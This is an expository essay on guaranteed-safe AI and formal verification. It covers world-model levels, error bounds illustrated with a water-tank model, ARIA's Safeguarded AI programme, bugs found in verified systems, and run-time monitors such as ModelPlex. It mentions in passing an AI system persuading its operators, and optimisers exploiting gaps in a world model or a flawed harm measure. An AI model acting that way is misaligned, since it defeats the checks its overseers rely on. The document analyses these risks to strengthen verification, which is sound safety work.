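| Level | World model | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Anything |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Mechanisms absent from the training data, with no way to look for the gap |
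| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed | Mechanisms that people's models also omit |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Whatever the experts overlook |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Facts about how matter happens to be arranged |
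| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing, but few useful specifications pass |

At level 5, an engineer could prove that the tank's controller never orders an inflow above 7, because that concerns only the controller's output. The engineer could not prove that the tank never overflows, because some possible world contains a storm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to use models at different levels, with stronger models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for its interactions with society.

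People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI system. They suggest a nondeterministic world model instead, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. Kosoy's traffic model represented drivers this way.

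It is hard to decide how large the set should be. If households can choose only how much water to draw, the set is small and the guarantee is useful, but it does not cover a resident who empties a can of solvent into the tank. If the set includes everything a person could physically do, it includes an operator opening the inflow by hand and leaving it open, and then no controller can guarantee anything. The problem is worse for an AI system that talks to its operators. Either the model assumes the system could persuade them to do anything, or it excludes some kinds of persuasion based on a psychological theory that nobody can yet prove.

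### Sound abstraction of the tank

A sound abstraction is a coarse model that allows every behaviour a more detailed model can produce. The formal definition, in slightly changed notation, has three parts:

- f takes a detailed state to a distribution over the next detailed state.
- r takes a detailed state to the coarse states that can stand for it.
- g takes a coarse state to what the coarse model predicts next.

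The abstraction is sound if

(f, then r) ⪯ (r, then g)

The left side is the result of running the detailed model for one step and then dropping the detail, while the right side is the result of dropping the detail first and then running the coarse model. The symbol ⪯ means that every outcome possible on the left is also possible on the right. Dalrymple and colleagues write g as giving a single distribution, but for the tank, g must give a set, as m does.

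Let the detailed model of the tank include rain:

next level = level + inflow − demand + rain

Demand is between 2 and 4, and rain is between 0 and 1. The detailed state is the level and the weather, and r drops the weather. The coarse model therefore contains only the level, which falls by between 1 and 4 units an hour before counting the inflow.

In the detailed model, the net loss is demand minus rain. It ranges from 1, when demand is 2 and rain is 1, to 4, when demand is 4 and no rain falls. The coarse model therefore allows every level the detailed model can reach, so the abstraction is sound. This holds for any probability of rain and any dependence between rain and demand, because the coarse model allows every distribution over its band. Applying the same argument to each hour extends the result to any number of hours. If limiting the inflow to 101 minus the level keeps the coarse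 tank at or below 100, it also keeps the detailed tank at or below 100.

The coarse model also allows sequences that the detailed one might exclude, such as a net loss of 1 in every hour of a drought. These extra sequences lower the permitted inflow but cannot make the proof wrong. If the detailed model allowed 1.5 units of rain, the check would fail, and the verifier could return an hour with a net loss of 0.5 as a counterexample.

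But the proof compares the coarse model with a detailed model that someone also had to write. Neither model includes the valve sometimes sticking shut, so the check succeeds even though the real tank reaches 101 when the valve sticks at level 95 with an inflow of 6. Proving soundness has moved the structural assumption from the coarse model to the detailed one. That is often progress, because an engineer can compare "at most 1 unit of rain an hour" with weather records, but the detailed model's list of mechanisms is still an assumption.

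### Ending the chain at physics

An engineer could answer by proving the detailed model sound against a still more detailed one, and so on. Dalrymple and colleagues propose ending this chain at the fundamental laws of physics. Physics is unfinished, but they see good reason to think that its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to require that the system stay within the domains where the theories hold.

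This is the best available answer to the problem of the missing valve, because the laws of physics are the one detailed model whose structure hardly anyone doubts in everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues see the immense amount of computation as the main difficulty. They hope to reduce it by building models in layers, as scientists do when they describe fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

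They also add a caveat in a footnote, though it deserves more space. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on what human cells are like. Such facts are initial conditions, which people have to learn from observation.

The caveat applies to every structural error in the tank and the plant. A sticking valve, a pipe past the houses and a rattle that the operators can hear are all arrangements of matter that physics allows. If the world model is physics, a missing mechanism becomes an arrangement outside the assumed set of initial conditions. The error then looks parametric, but it is no easier to find. If the set included every arrangement that fits the engineer's observations, it would cover the pipe, but it would also contain a great many arrangements in which the tank overflows whatever anyone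 does.

### An allowance for error

Dalrymple and colleagues do not assume that the world model is perfect. In what they call a very simple example, a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. They conclude that the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)^n

If the model is right at every step, it allows the real history, so the proof applies to that history. The probability of no error in n steps is the probability of none at step 1, times the probability of none at step 2 given none before, and so on, where each factor is at least 1 − e.

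If e is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability of safety over 10,000 steps is about 37 per cent. For a tank with hourly decisions, 10,000 steps is about 14 months. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over the same period requires an e of about one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying the system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This raises the bound in each certificate, to 99 per cent for a period of 100 steps. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the bound falls back to 37 per cent unless people find and correct errors between periods.

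The derivation holds only if e bounds the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. A bound on the unconditional chance at each step is not enough. Suppose a part will fail in exactly one of the next 10,000 hours, each equally likely. A model that omits this failure has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong in any given hour, but it is certain to be wrong at some point in the 10,000 hours.

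Persistent errors can instead make the bound far too low. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the pipe runs past the houses, the model is either right in every hour or wrong whenever the inflow is high. Setting e to 0.01 gives a bound of practically zero over 10,000 hours, even though the model has a 99 per cent chance of being right throughout. Structural errors are usually of this kind. A single probability that the structure is wrong describes them better than a rate per step, but it is harder to estimate because past steps are not independent trials of whether the structure is right.

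### Distance from the uncertainty set

The allowance treats the model as right or wrong at each step, which suits a model that only lists possible results. For a model made of probability distributions, total variation distance gives a more general bound. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the verifier has shown that harm has probability at most ε under every distribution in the uncertainty set, and that the real distribution over histories, under the chosen policy, is within d of some member. Harm is an event, so

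real probability of harm ≤ ε + d

If the model allows any member of the set at each step, and the real distribution at every step is within e of the set, then d is at most 1 − (1 − e)^n. When ε is zero, this gives the earlier allowance. When ε is 1 per cent and e is 0.0001, the bound on harm is about 2 per cent after 100 steps and 64 per cent after 10,000.

This bound remains informative when the model assigns zero probability to a harm, whereas relative entropy becomes infinite. Suppose the operator keeps the narrow tank model, with demand between 2 and 4 and no rain, and the chance of rain in any hour is at most 1 per cent. The distance per step is then at most 0.01, and the guaranteed probability of no overflow falls to 37 per cent after 100 hours. Widening the band to cover the rain reduces permitted inflow by 1 unit and leaves the guarantee unchanged. Over-approximation is therefore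 much better for an error that someone has thought of. The allowance is for errors that no one has thought of, for which d is unknown.

The distance covers only the outcomes on the list, so a d measured on water levels alone ignores contamination.

### Fixing the error rate before choosing the policy

The value of e depends on which states the system visits, and therefore on the policy. The operator's records come from hours with a low inflow, when the tank model is right, so an engineer who estimates e from them will find it close to zero. But under a new policy that refills the tank every night with a high inflow, the model will be wrong every night because of the pipe past the houses.

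Optimisation makes such an accident more likely. Suppose 1,000 policies pass verification. The model is right about 999 of them and wrong about one, which looks the most productive because the model omits its main drawback. A random pick has a 0.1 per cent chance of selecting that policy, but an optimiser that picks whichever policy looks most productive will always select it.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe related problems. They warn that an AI system can exploit a flawed measure of harm in the specification, and that using powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They also point out that a million safe miles of test driving may stop being good evidence of safety if people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. A world model fitted to data from those miles would have the same weakness.

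An engineer can fix e before choosing the policy only if e holds for every state and action available to the policy, or if the specification confines the policy to conditions that the evidence covers. The requirement to stay within well-tested physics confines the policy in this way. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate e after choosing the policy, using new observations of that policy in operation, which means running it before the guarantee exists.

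### ARIA's first thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the position paper, was the programme's first director. The plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) was for AI systems to help people build a "gatekeeper" that would check an autonomous AI system against a world model before letting it act. Teams of people would audit the world models, because everything else in the plan would depend on them.

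Dalrymple wanted a single framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, "within one monad". A monad here is a rule for chaining uncertain steps so that the result of one feeds into the next. Dalrymple argued that probability alone was not enough, because some spaces of possibilities have no given probabilities and no natural starting point for assigning them.

The thesis also set criteria for the first applications. They had to be "known in principle", which ruled out areas without a solid scientific consensus or where measurement is very hard. The difficulty should instead be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts". They also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in initial conditions would not swamp the predictions. Electricity grids and supply chains fit these criteria well. Climate prediction, also a candidate, fits them less well because climate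 models share errors.

These criteria provide much of the protection against structural error. The mathematics can express ignorance about a mechanism once someone has allowed for that mechanism in the model, and the choice of domain is meant to keep the number of unsuspected mechanisms small. Dalrymple acknowledged in a footnote that a fully transparent model can still encode bias in its overall structure, in ways that are hard to notice.

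### Putting uncertain parts together

A model of a national grid will be written in separate parts, which the framework has to combine. According to the first thesis, one obstacle was that in the known ways of combining probability with Knightian choice, the answer could depend on the order of two unrelated parts. One workshop question was whether naming the variables would fix this.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) show in *Compositional imprecise probability* that the credal set depends on whether components share an unknown or have separate ones. Their example can be adapted to tanks. A fair coin decides whether the north or the south tank fills, and the tank floods if its valve fails, which happens with unknown probability. If both tanks share one valve, a northern flood is exactly as likely as a southern one. If they have separate valves, a northern flood could have probability 1/2 and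 a southern one zero. The credal set for the shared valve is a line, and the one for separate valves is a four-sided region that contains it.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that two natural rules of reasoning make these cases indistinguishable if Knightian choices have no names. One rule lets unrelated steps be reordered, and the other lets a step that occurs in both branches of an "if" move in front of it. Naming each choice removes the conflict, since two uses of the same name refer to the same unknown. The resulting bounds are at least as tight as those of the older method, and sometimes tighter. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that adding further equations to the theory would either merge different credal sets or prevent parts from being combined freely.

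The tighter bounds depend on a causal assumption. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and then an unknown process with a single name chooses heads or tails. In the named theory, the process cannot respond to the coin, so the two match with probability exactly 1/2. In the older theory it can, so the probability of a match may be anything from 0 to 1. A modeller who suspects a response can allow for it by using one name after heads and another after tails. Using a single name when the process does respond is a structural error of the same kind as treating demand as independent of inflow. Separate names are the cautious default because they only enlarge the set.

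A later paper, *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026), turns the theory into a working programming language. Its programs can use ordinary coins, which have a fixed probability, and Knightian coins, whose probability is left unspecified between 0 and 1. For a robot that needs two successful moves, each with a probability of success between 0.6 and 0.9, the program calculates that the overall chance of success is between 0.36 and 0.81. With k unknowns there are 2^k extreme cases to try, so the language also offers a quicker method whose bounds are valid but may be loose.

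A Knightian coin can also choose between two mechanisms, such as a tank with the pipe past the houses and one without it. The language can therefore represent ignorance about structure as well as about parameter values, provided the programmer has written both branches. The worst case is always some combination of the branches in the program.

### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the largest machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI systems were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical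 systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

ARIA gave speed as a reason for turning to software, but software also suits the method. Everything that can reach a firewall over the network is a string of bits, so a verifier can allow for any string and still prove something useful about what gets through. Allowing every possible message may therefore weaken the firewall's guarantee very little, whereas allowing every possible distribution left no guarantee for the tank beyond the worst outcome.

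Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The plan still aims for a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and its initial focus is cybersecurity. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

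The thesis also proposes work on scientific models of the climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy. These domains have "uncertain causal structure", and Ammann suggests that they may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The thesis does not define consistency, but a reasonable reading is that tools would check whether a model's parts agree with one another and with the evidence.

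Such checks would be valuable because they would catch errors like a tank model in which the level cannot pass 100 when the gauge reads 101. But consistency is much weaker than the guarantee in the 2024 definition. The three versions of the plant that left identical records would all pass a consistency check, even though their harm rates differed. The suggestion is sensible for these domains, but adopting it means accepting that verification cannot establish the causal structure there.

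### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

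Dickson also argues that the threats people care about most are too complex to model and that the data on initial conditions do not exist. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, but the leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Dickson doubts that AI will help with the modelling before it is too late, and asks how anyone could confirm that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof.

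The reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. For the same reason, a nondeterministic model, such as the tank's band from 1 to 4, does not need complete initial conditions. Dickson is therefore wrong to suppose that a guarantee requires an exact simulation.

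Dickson also overstates the target by saying that the field hopes for failure rates of 0 per cent in complex physical systems. As Martínez Suñé pointed out in a comment, the position paper allows specifications that include probabilities of harm.

Ammann's own example is still open to structural error. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can help the virus enter a cell, it is not virulent. The test over-approximates, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is far easier than simulating a body, but it is sound only if those protein pairs are the virus's only way into a cell. They certainly don't cover every way a sequence could cause harm. Dickson had already mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the sequence directly into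 human DNA.

Further routes are hard to rule out in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points to structures recently discovered in the human gut whose function is unknown. Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents soft rubber with extra springs. It shows that a rough abstraction can work well, but Ammann says nobody has certified a bound on the abstraction's error.

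One commenter on the reply called the idea of useful, sound over-approximations "risible" and added that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

The second complaint is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can warn when the model fails. Another reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which is the same problem that the persuasive AI system raises. Ammann's reply recommends the method for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Ammann and Dickson largely agree that software verification is worthwhile.

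### Whether every method needs a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer their critics more generally, arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument against someone who prefers testing, because testers assume that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests, and they rarely write down what that requires.

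But a world model states only some of its assumptions. An auditor of the first tank model can read that demand lies between 2 and 4 and ask for the evidence. The model also assumes, by omission, that rain never falls, that the inflow pipe passes no houses and that the valve never sticks, and the auditor has to think of each of these unaided.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a planner needs a model that is accurate along the path it means to take, and can choose a path it understands, while a verifier needs a model that covers every relevant effect of every policy it might approve. An AI system could therefore have a model good enough to carry out a dangerous plan but not good enough to verify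 that a policy is safe.

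## Verified systems that met behaviour outside their models

A complete world model looks most achievable for software, and verified software is older than guaranteed-safe AI. Programmers have published machine-checked proofs of working systems since the 2000s, so others have had time to attack those systems and search them for bugs.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system runs on several computers and must keep those computers' copies of the data consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are easy to get wrong, and all three systems came with proofs that their code followed them.

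Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with network and file system faults that can occur in practice, such as duplicated messages and half-finished disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months.

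| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A duplicated message makes an old value overwrite a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample program passes whatever happens |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, the build tool accepts any program |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. The proofs rely on a description of how this layer behaves, and that description is a small world model. Many of the 11 bugs were structural errors in the description. For instance, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its implementation sends messages by a method that can lose or repeat them.

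One Verdi bug was in code generated from the verified part. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the program bringing it up to date ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not model memory use, so the outcome space did not include running out of memory.

The specification could also be too weak. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to include that property, but a programmer who assumed it did would have had no protection against repeated requests.

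The search found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. That is impressive, although three research prototypes are a small sample and the search concentrated on source code, so it could have missed bugs elsewhere. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols, and every system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. The proofs worked for the parts they covered, and the bugs in the verified systems clustered at the boundary of what had been modelled.

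The interface code was also short, typically a few hundred lines, and a testing kit aimed at it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A water tank or an electricity grid has no such compact boundary with the rest of the world, so this part of the result is harder to apply to them.

### What seL4 assumes about hardware

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code matched its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, they later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved that the specification implies strong security properties, including confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn another's secrets without permission.

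*seL4 & Family* (Andronick, 2018) lists the assumptions behind the seL4 kernel's proofs. The few parts written in assembly code must be correct, as must the start-up code, the hardware and the kernel's management of some hardware, such as caches. The configuration must be secure. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be trusted or have that ability switched off. This last assumption restricts how people may use the kernel instead of modelling what the devices might do. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the work began, presented a confidentiality theorem for 8,830 lines of C. The theorem also ruled out interrupts from devices.

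The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states: "We know this not to be the case." The missing channels involve time. Programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory, and each can slow the other down by displacing its data. A program that times its own work can therefore learn something about what the other has been doing. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel, but its model has no clock, so this leak lies outside the outcome space, as contamination did for the tank.

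In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, and they produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. This memory disturbance exposed a different gap in the kernel's model, which can describe a changed bit but has no mechanism by which reading one address alters another.

Andronick's list of assumptions includes "correct hardware behaviours", so a flipped bit does not refute the theorem. But before 2014, an auditor could have read that assumption many times without considering that accessing one row of memory might flip bits in neighbouring rows. The assumption is broad enough to cover every hardware fault, which also makes it almost impossible to check.

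Widening the model to allow bit flips helps only if the model also limits them. If any bit may flip at any time, the kernel can guarantee nothing, because a flip could rewrite its table of permissions. A designer could instead assume at most one flip per word of memory, which common error-correcting memory can repair. But like the tank's wider demand interval, this limit can be exceeded, and researchers have since produced more flips in a word than such memory can handle.

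Adding time to the model is also more work than it sounds. The kernel's developers have built mechanisms, known as time protection, that keep programs from affecting one another's timing. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the verification of these mechanisms as work in progress. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, deals with one obstacle. Even if a C program behaves in the same way as a Haskell version that uses only addresses in its own partition, the C program may use addresses outside it, because two programs can compute the same results while touching different addresses. Those addresses affect what is in the cache. A proof of sound abstraction carries over only the behaviour that both models describe, so a new variable has to be added to every model in the chain.

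### Red teams and verified aircraft

The proofs still have some use against real attackers. In 2012 DARPA, the American defence research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers then tried to take control.

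The red team had broken into the original quadcopter without much trouble. After the rebuild, they could not break in, even with six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect. On the helicopter's mission computer, which ran seL4, they started with full control of one compartment of unverified software. They could crash that compartment but could not get out of it or interfere with the flight.

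The engineers had verified only part of the system. They used a proved kernel, wrote much of the new code in languages that rule out memory errors, and isolated some of the old software in compartments. The helicopter trial therefore tested the property that the proof covered, separation, against people who were trying to break it, and the property held. The result is good evidence about intrusion through software, but little evidence about a forged satellite-navigation signal, which correct software would process correctly while guiding the helicopter to the wrong place.

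### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the firm Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

Claude started with fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and check for crashes. It turned each test into a theorem that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems cover 239 entry points, or places where a test calls a library. The project took a few weeks.

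The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody needs to read them, because the proof checker Rocq has a small program, called a kernel, that checks every step. People still have to judge the theorem and the model of the computer. In that model, each program is a single-threaded, self-contained binary for RISC-V processors, running on a modelled version of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The model therefore accounts for memory, which Verdi's proof left out. It does not cover multithreading, code loaded from shared libraries or faulty hardware.

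The theorem also allows a library to give wrong answers, as long as it does not crash or fail an assertion. Most servers and desktop computers do not use RISC-V, and the same source code compiled for x86 is a different binary, which needs its own proof and a model of a more complicated instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof that covers a whole x86 Linux process from start to finish.

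Anthropic's project also shows how to test a specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, but this one cannot establish that the account is right. Checking a model against the system it describes still requires running the system, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all edge cases that were already known.

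### Checking the model while the system runs

A run-time monitor makes that comparison continuously. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives the monitor from the safety proof. They designed it for systems in which a computer controls something physical, such as a train or a robot, but the water tank is enough to show the steps.

The engineer first writes the controller and its surroundings as one model and proves it safe. The original tank model can serve as an example, with demand between 2 and 4 and inflow u between 0 and 102 − x, where x is the level.

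The next step is to ask what it would mean for an observed hour to fit the model. If the level was x and is now x⁺, some permitted demand d must explain the change:

there is a d with 2 ≤ d ≤ 4 and x⁺ = x + u − d

A computer controlling a train has no time to search for such a d, so ModelPlex removes it beforehand by logical deduction. For the tank, this gives

x + u − 4 ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + u − 2

This inequality is the model monitor. It contains only measured quantities and takes almost no time to check. The deduction is much harder for real systems, which involve differential equations, but ModelPlex carries it out as a formal proof, so the check is as trustworthy as the original theorem.

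A separate controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. For the tank, it requires 0 ≤ u ≤ 102 − x. If an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, outputs a value outside this range, a fallback controller takes over and might close the inflow.

If both checks have passed in every hour so far, then

x⁺ ≤ x + u − 2 ≤ x + (102 − x) − 2 = 100

This line contains no assumption about demand. The original theorem guaranteed safety if the model was right. The monitored version guarantees safety as long as the hours observed so far fit the model, even if the model is wrong about rain, pipes and valves.

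Suppose the level is 60, the inflow is 5, the town draws 2 and a shower adds 1. The model allows a new level between 61 and 63, but the gauge reads 64, so the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback closes the inflow while the tank is still far from full. If the town had drawn 3, the gauge would have read 63, and the rain would have gone unnoticed and done no harm.

At level 95 with an inflow of 7, the same shower raises the tank to 101, and the alarm and the overflow happen at the same time. Mitsch and Platzer address this with a prediction monitor, which accepts a decision only if the system would stay safe until the next check even if its surroundings depart from the model by a stated amount. Allowing for 1 unit of rain lowers the permitted inflow to 6, just as the wider demand interval did. The engineer no longer has to assume that the model is right forever, but still has to assume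 a limit on how wrong it can be in the coming hour.

ARIA's programme, too, plans to use run-time monitoring alongside its proofs.

### Betting against a credal set

The tank's monitor can treat one bad reading as a contradiction because that reading is impossible under the model. Most models of real equipment allow for occasional odd results. If the model allows a gauge to misread the level in up to 1 hour in 100, a single alarm doesn't show that the model is wrong, and the engineer needs a way to decide how many alarms are enough to reject it.

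One credal set contains all laws under which the probability of an alarm is at most 1 per cent in every hour, whatever has happened before. It includes laws under which alarms depend on the weather, the controller's decisions or earlier alarms. A bettor can test all these laws together, though testing them one at a time would be hopeless.

The bettor starts with a stake of 1. After every hour with an alarm the stake is multiplied by 10.9, and after every other hour by 0.9. If the probability of an alarm is p, the expected multiplier is

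10.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 10p

which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 1 per cent. Under every law in the set, then, the bettor can never expect to gain.

Ville's inequality, which also supports the Bayesian guardrail for dependent data, gives the test. If the bettor stops as soon as the stake reaches 100, the expected stake is still at most 1, because stopping cannot make an unfavourable game favourable. The expected stake is also at least 100q, where q is the probability of having reached 100, so q is at most 1 per cent.

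Two alarms in the first two hours bring the stake to 10.9 × 10.9, or about 119. Under every law in the credal set, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, so either the true law is outside the set or an event that unlikely has occurred. Because the bound holds over any length of time, the engineer can check the stake after each hour. An ordinary significance test, repeated every hour, would eventually reject even a correct model.

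Any set of models can be tested this way, as long as the bettor's expected multiplier is at most 1 under every model in the set. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have rebuilt much of probability theory on such games, and the bettors in Appel and Kosoy's prediction market play a similar role.

The bet determines which errors the monitor will find. The table gives the typical number of hours this bet and a milder one need to reach 100. The milder bet multiplies the stake by 5 after an alarm and by 0.959 otherwise.

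| True alarm rate | Multipliers 10.9 and 0.9 | Multipliers 5 and 0.959 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | stake shrinks | about 600 |
| 5% | about 240 | about 110 |
| 20% | about 12 | about 16 |

The bolder bet loses money in the long run at any alarm rate below about 4.2 per cent, so it would usually fail to detect a rate three times the permitted one. An engineer who does not know what alarm rate to expect can split the stake equally between the two bets, and the combined stake is still a valid test.

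Late changes are also a problem, because quiet hours shrink the stake. After 500 quiet hours, the bolder bettor needs 24 alarms in a row to reach 100. If the engineer divides the stake into 1,000 shares and starts betting with a new share every hour, 5 alarms in a row are enough.

A stake that stays low is weak evidence that the model is right. The per-step error allowance in guaranteed-safe AI may have to be about one in a million. An operator would need about 3 million independent hours without an error, or 342 years, to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence from observation alone.

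### What monitoring misses

Both kinds of monitor compare the model with measurements, so they cannot detect contamination if the only gauge reads the level. A monitor that checks once an hour can miss an overflow that drains away before the next reading. In 2018 Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to systems with unmeasured quantities. The extended monitor checks whether any permitted values of those quantities would explain the readings. It can handle an unmeasured quantity only if the model includes it.

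It is hard even to find out which variables a learned world model contains. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on the safety of models that AI systems learn from experience. Some of these models, such as DeepMind's MuZero, predict only what is needed to choose rewarding actions. Such a model can represent two situations identically because their predicted rewards are the same, even though only one contains a hazard. In the survey's example, a robot's internal state no longer includes an obstacle that has passed out of sight, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. A monitor that reads the same internal state will also miss the obstacle, so it needs its own sensors.

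The first observation that contradicts the model could also be the harm itself, such as an explosion when an action blows up the plant. A monitor helps in such cases only if there is an earlier, less harmful sign and someone is watching it. The drifting gain was such a sign in the adaptive controller that unmodelled dynamics destabilised.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned a warehouse mainly from its central corridor. The robot notices a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. A monitor would raise no alarm however many successful trips the robot made along the corridor, and the next trip through the shortcut might end in a collision.

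Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for different parts of the environment, updating the estimates as data arrive, and having the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough experience of it. This is the right kind of approach because the verifier can withhold certification before anything goes wrong, but it is so far a research agenda. Delgrange says current estimates of such errors are conservative and often assume either a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, neither of which holds for a robot that is still learning.

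Under the same agenda, a language model writes new world models as programs when the robot meets something unfamiliar. A verifier checks each program against the specification and returns counterexamples. It would catch a program in which the robot's plan leads to a collision. But if a program leaves out the forklifts, the verifier can't find a collision with one, so the program would pass until the robot met a forklift.

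Finally, a fallback needs a model of its own. Closing the tank's inflow is a good fallback because it assumes so little. The level can then rise only if more rain falls than the town draws, whether the original error was the shower, the pipe past the houses or the sticking valve. But if the tank starts at 95 and the town draws 4 units an hour, the town will run out of water within a day.

A car's emergency braking depends on how well its tyres grip the road. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second stops in 25 metres. On ice, where it may slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres. If the safety proof and the fallback both assume a dry road, a monitor may detect no problem while the car cruises at a steady speed, because cruising requires little grip. In that case, people learn that the fallback does not work only when something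 else triggers the brakes. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern about learned systems in which the same network predicts the future and judges whether an action is safe, because one error can then corrupt both.

Train drivers guard against this with a running brake test, in which they brake briefly soon after setting off, while there is still plenty of track ahead. This lets them measure the fallback's performance rather than assume it, though only for the rails the train has already crossed.
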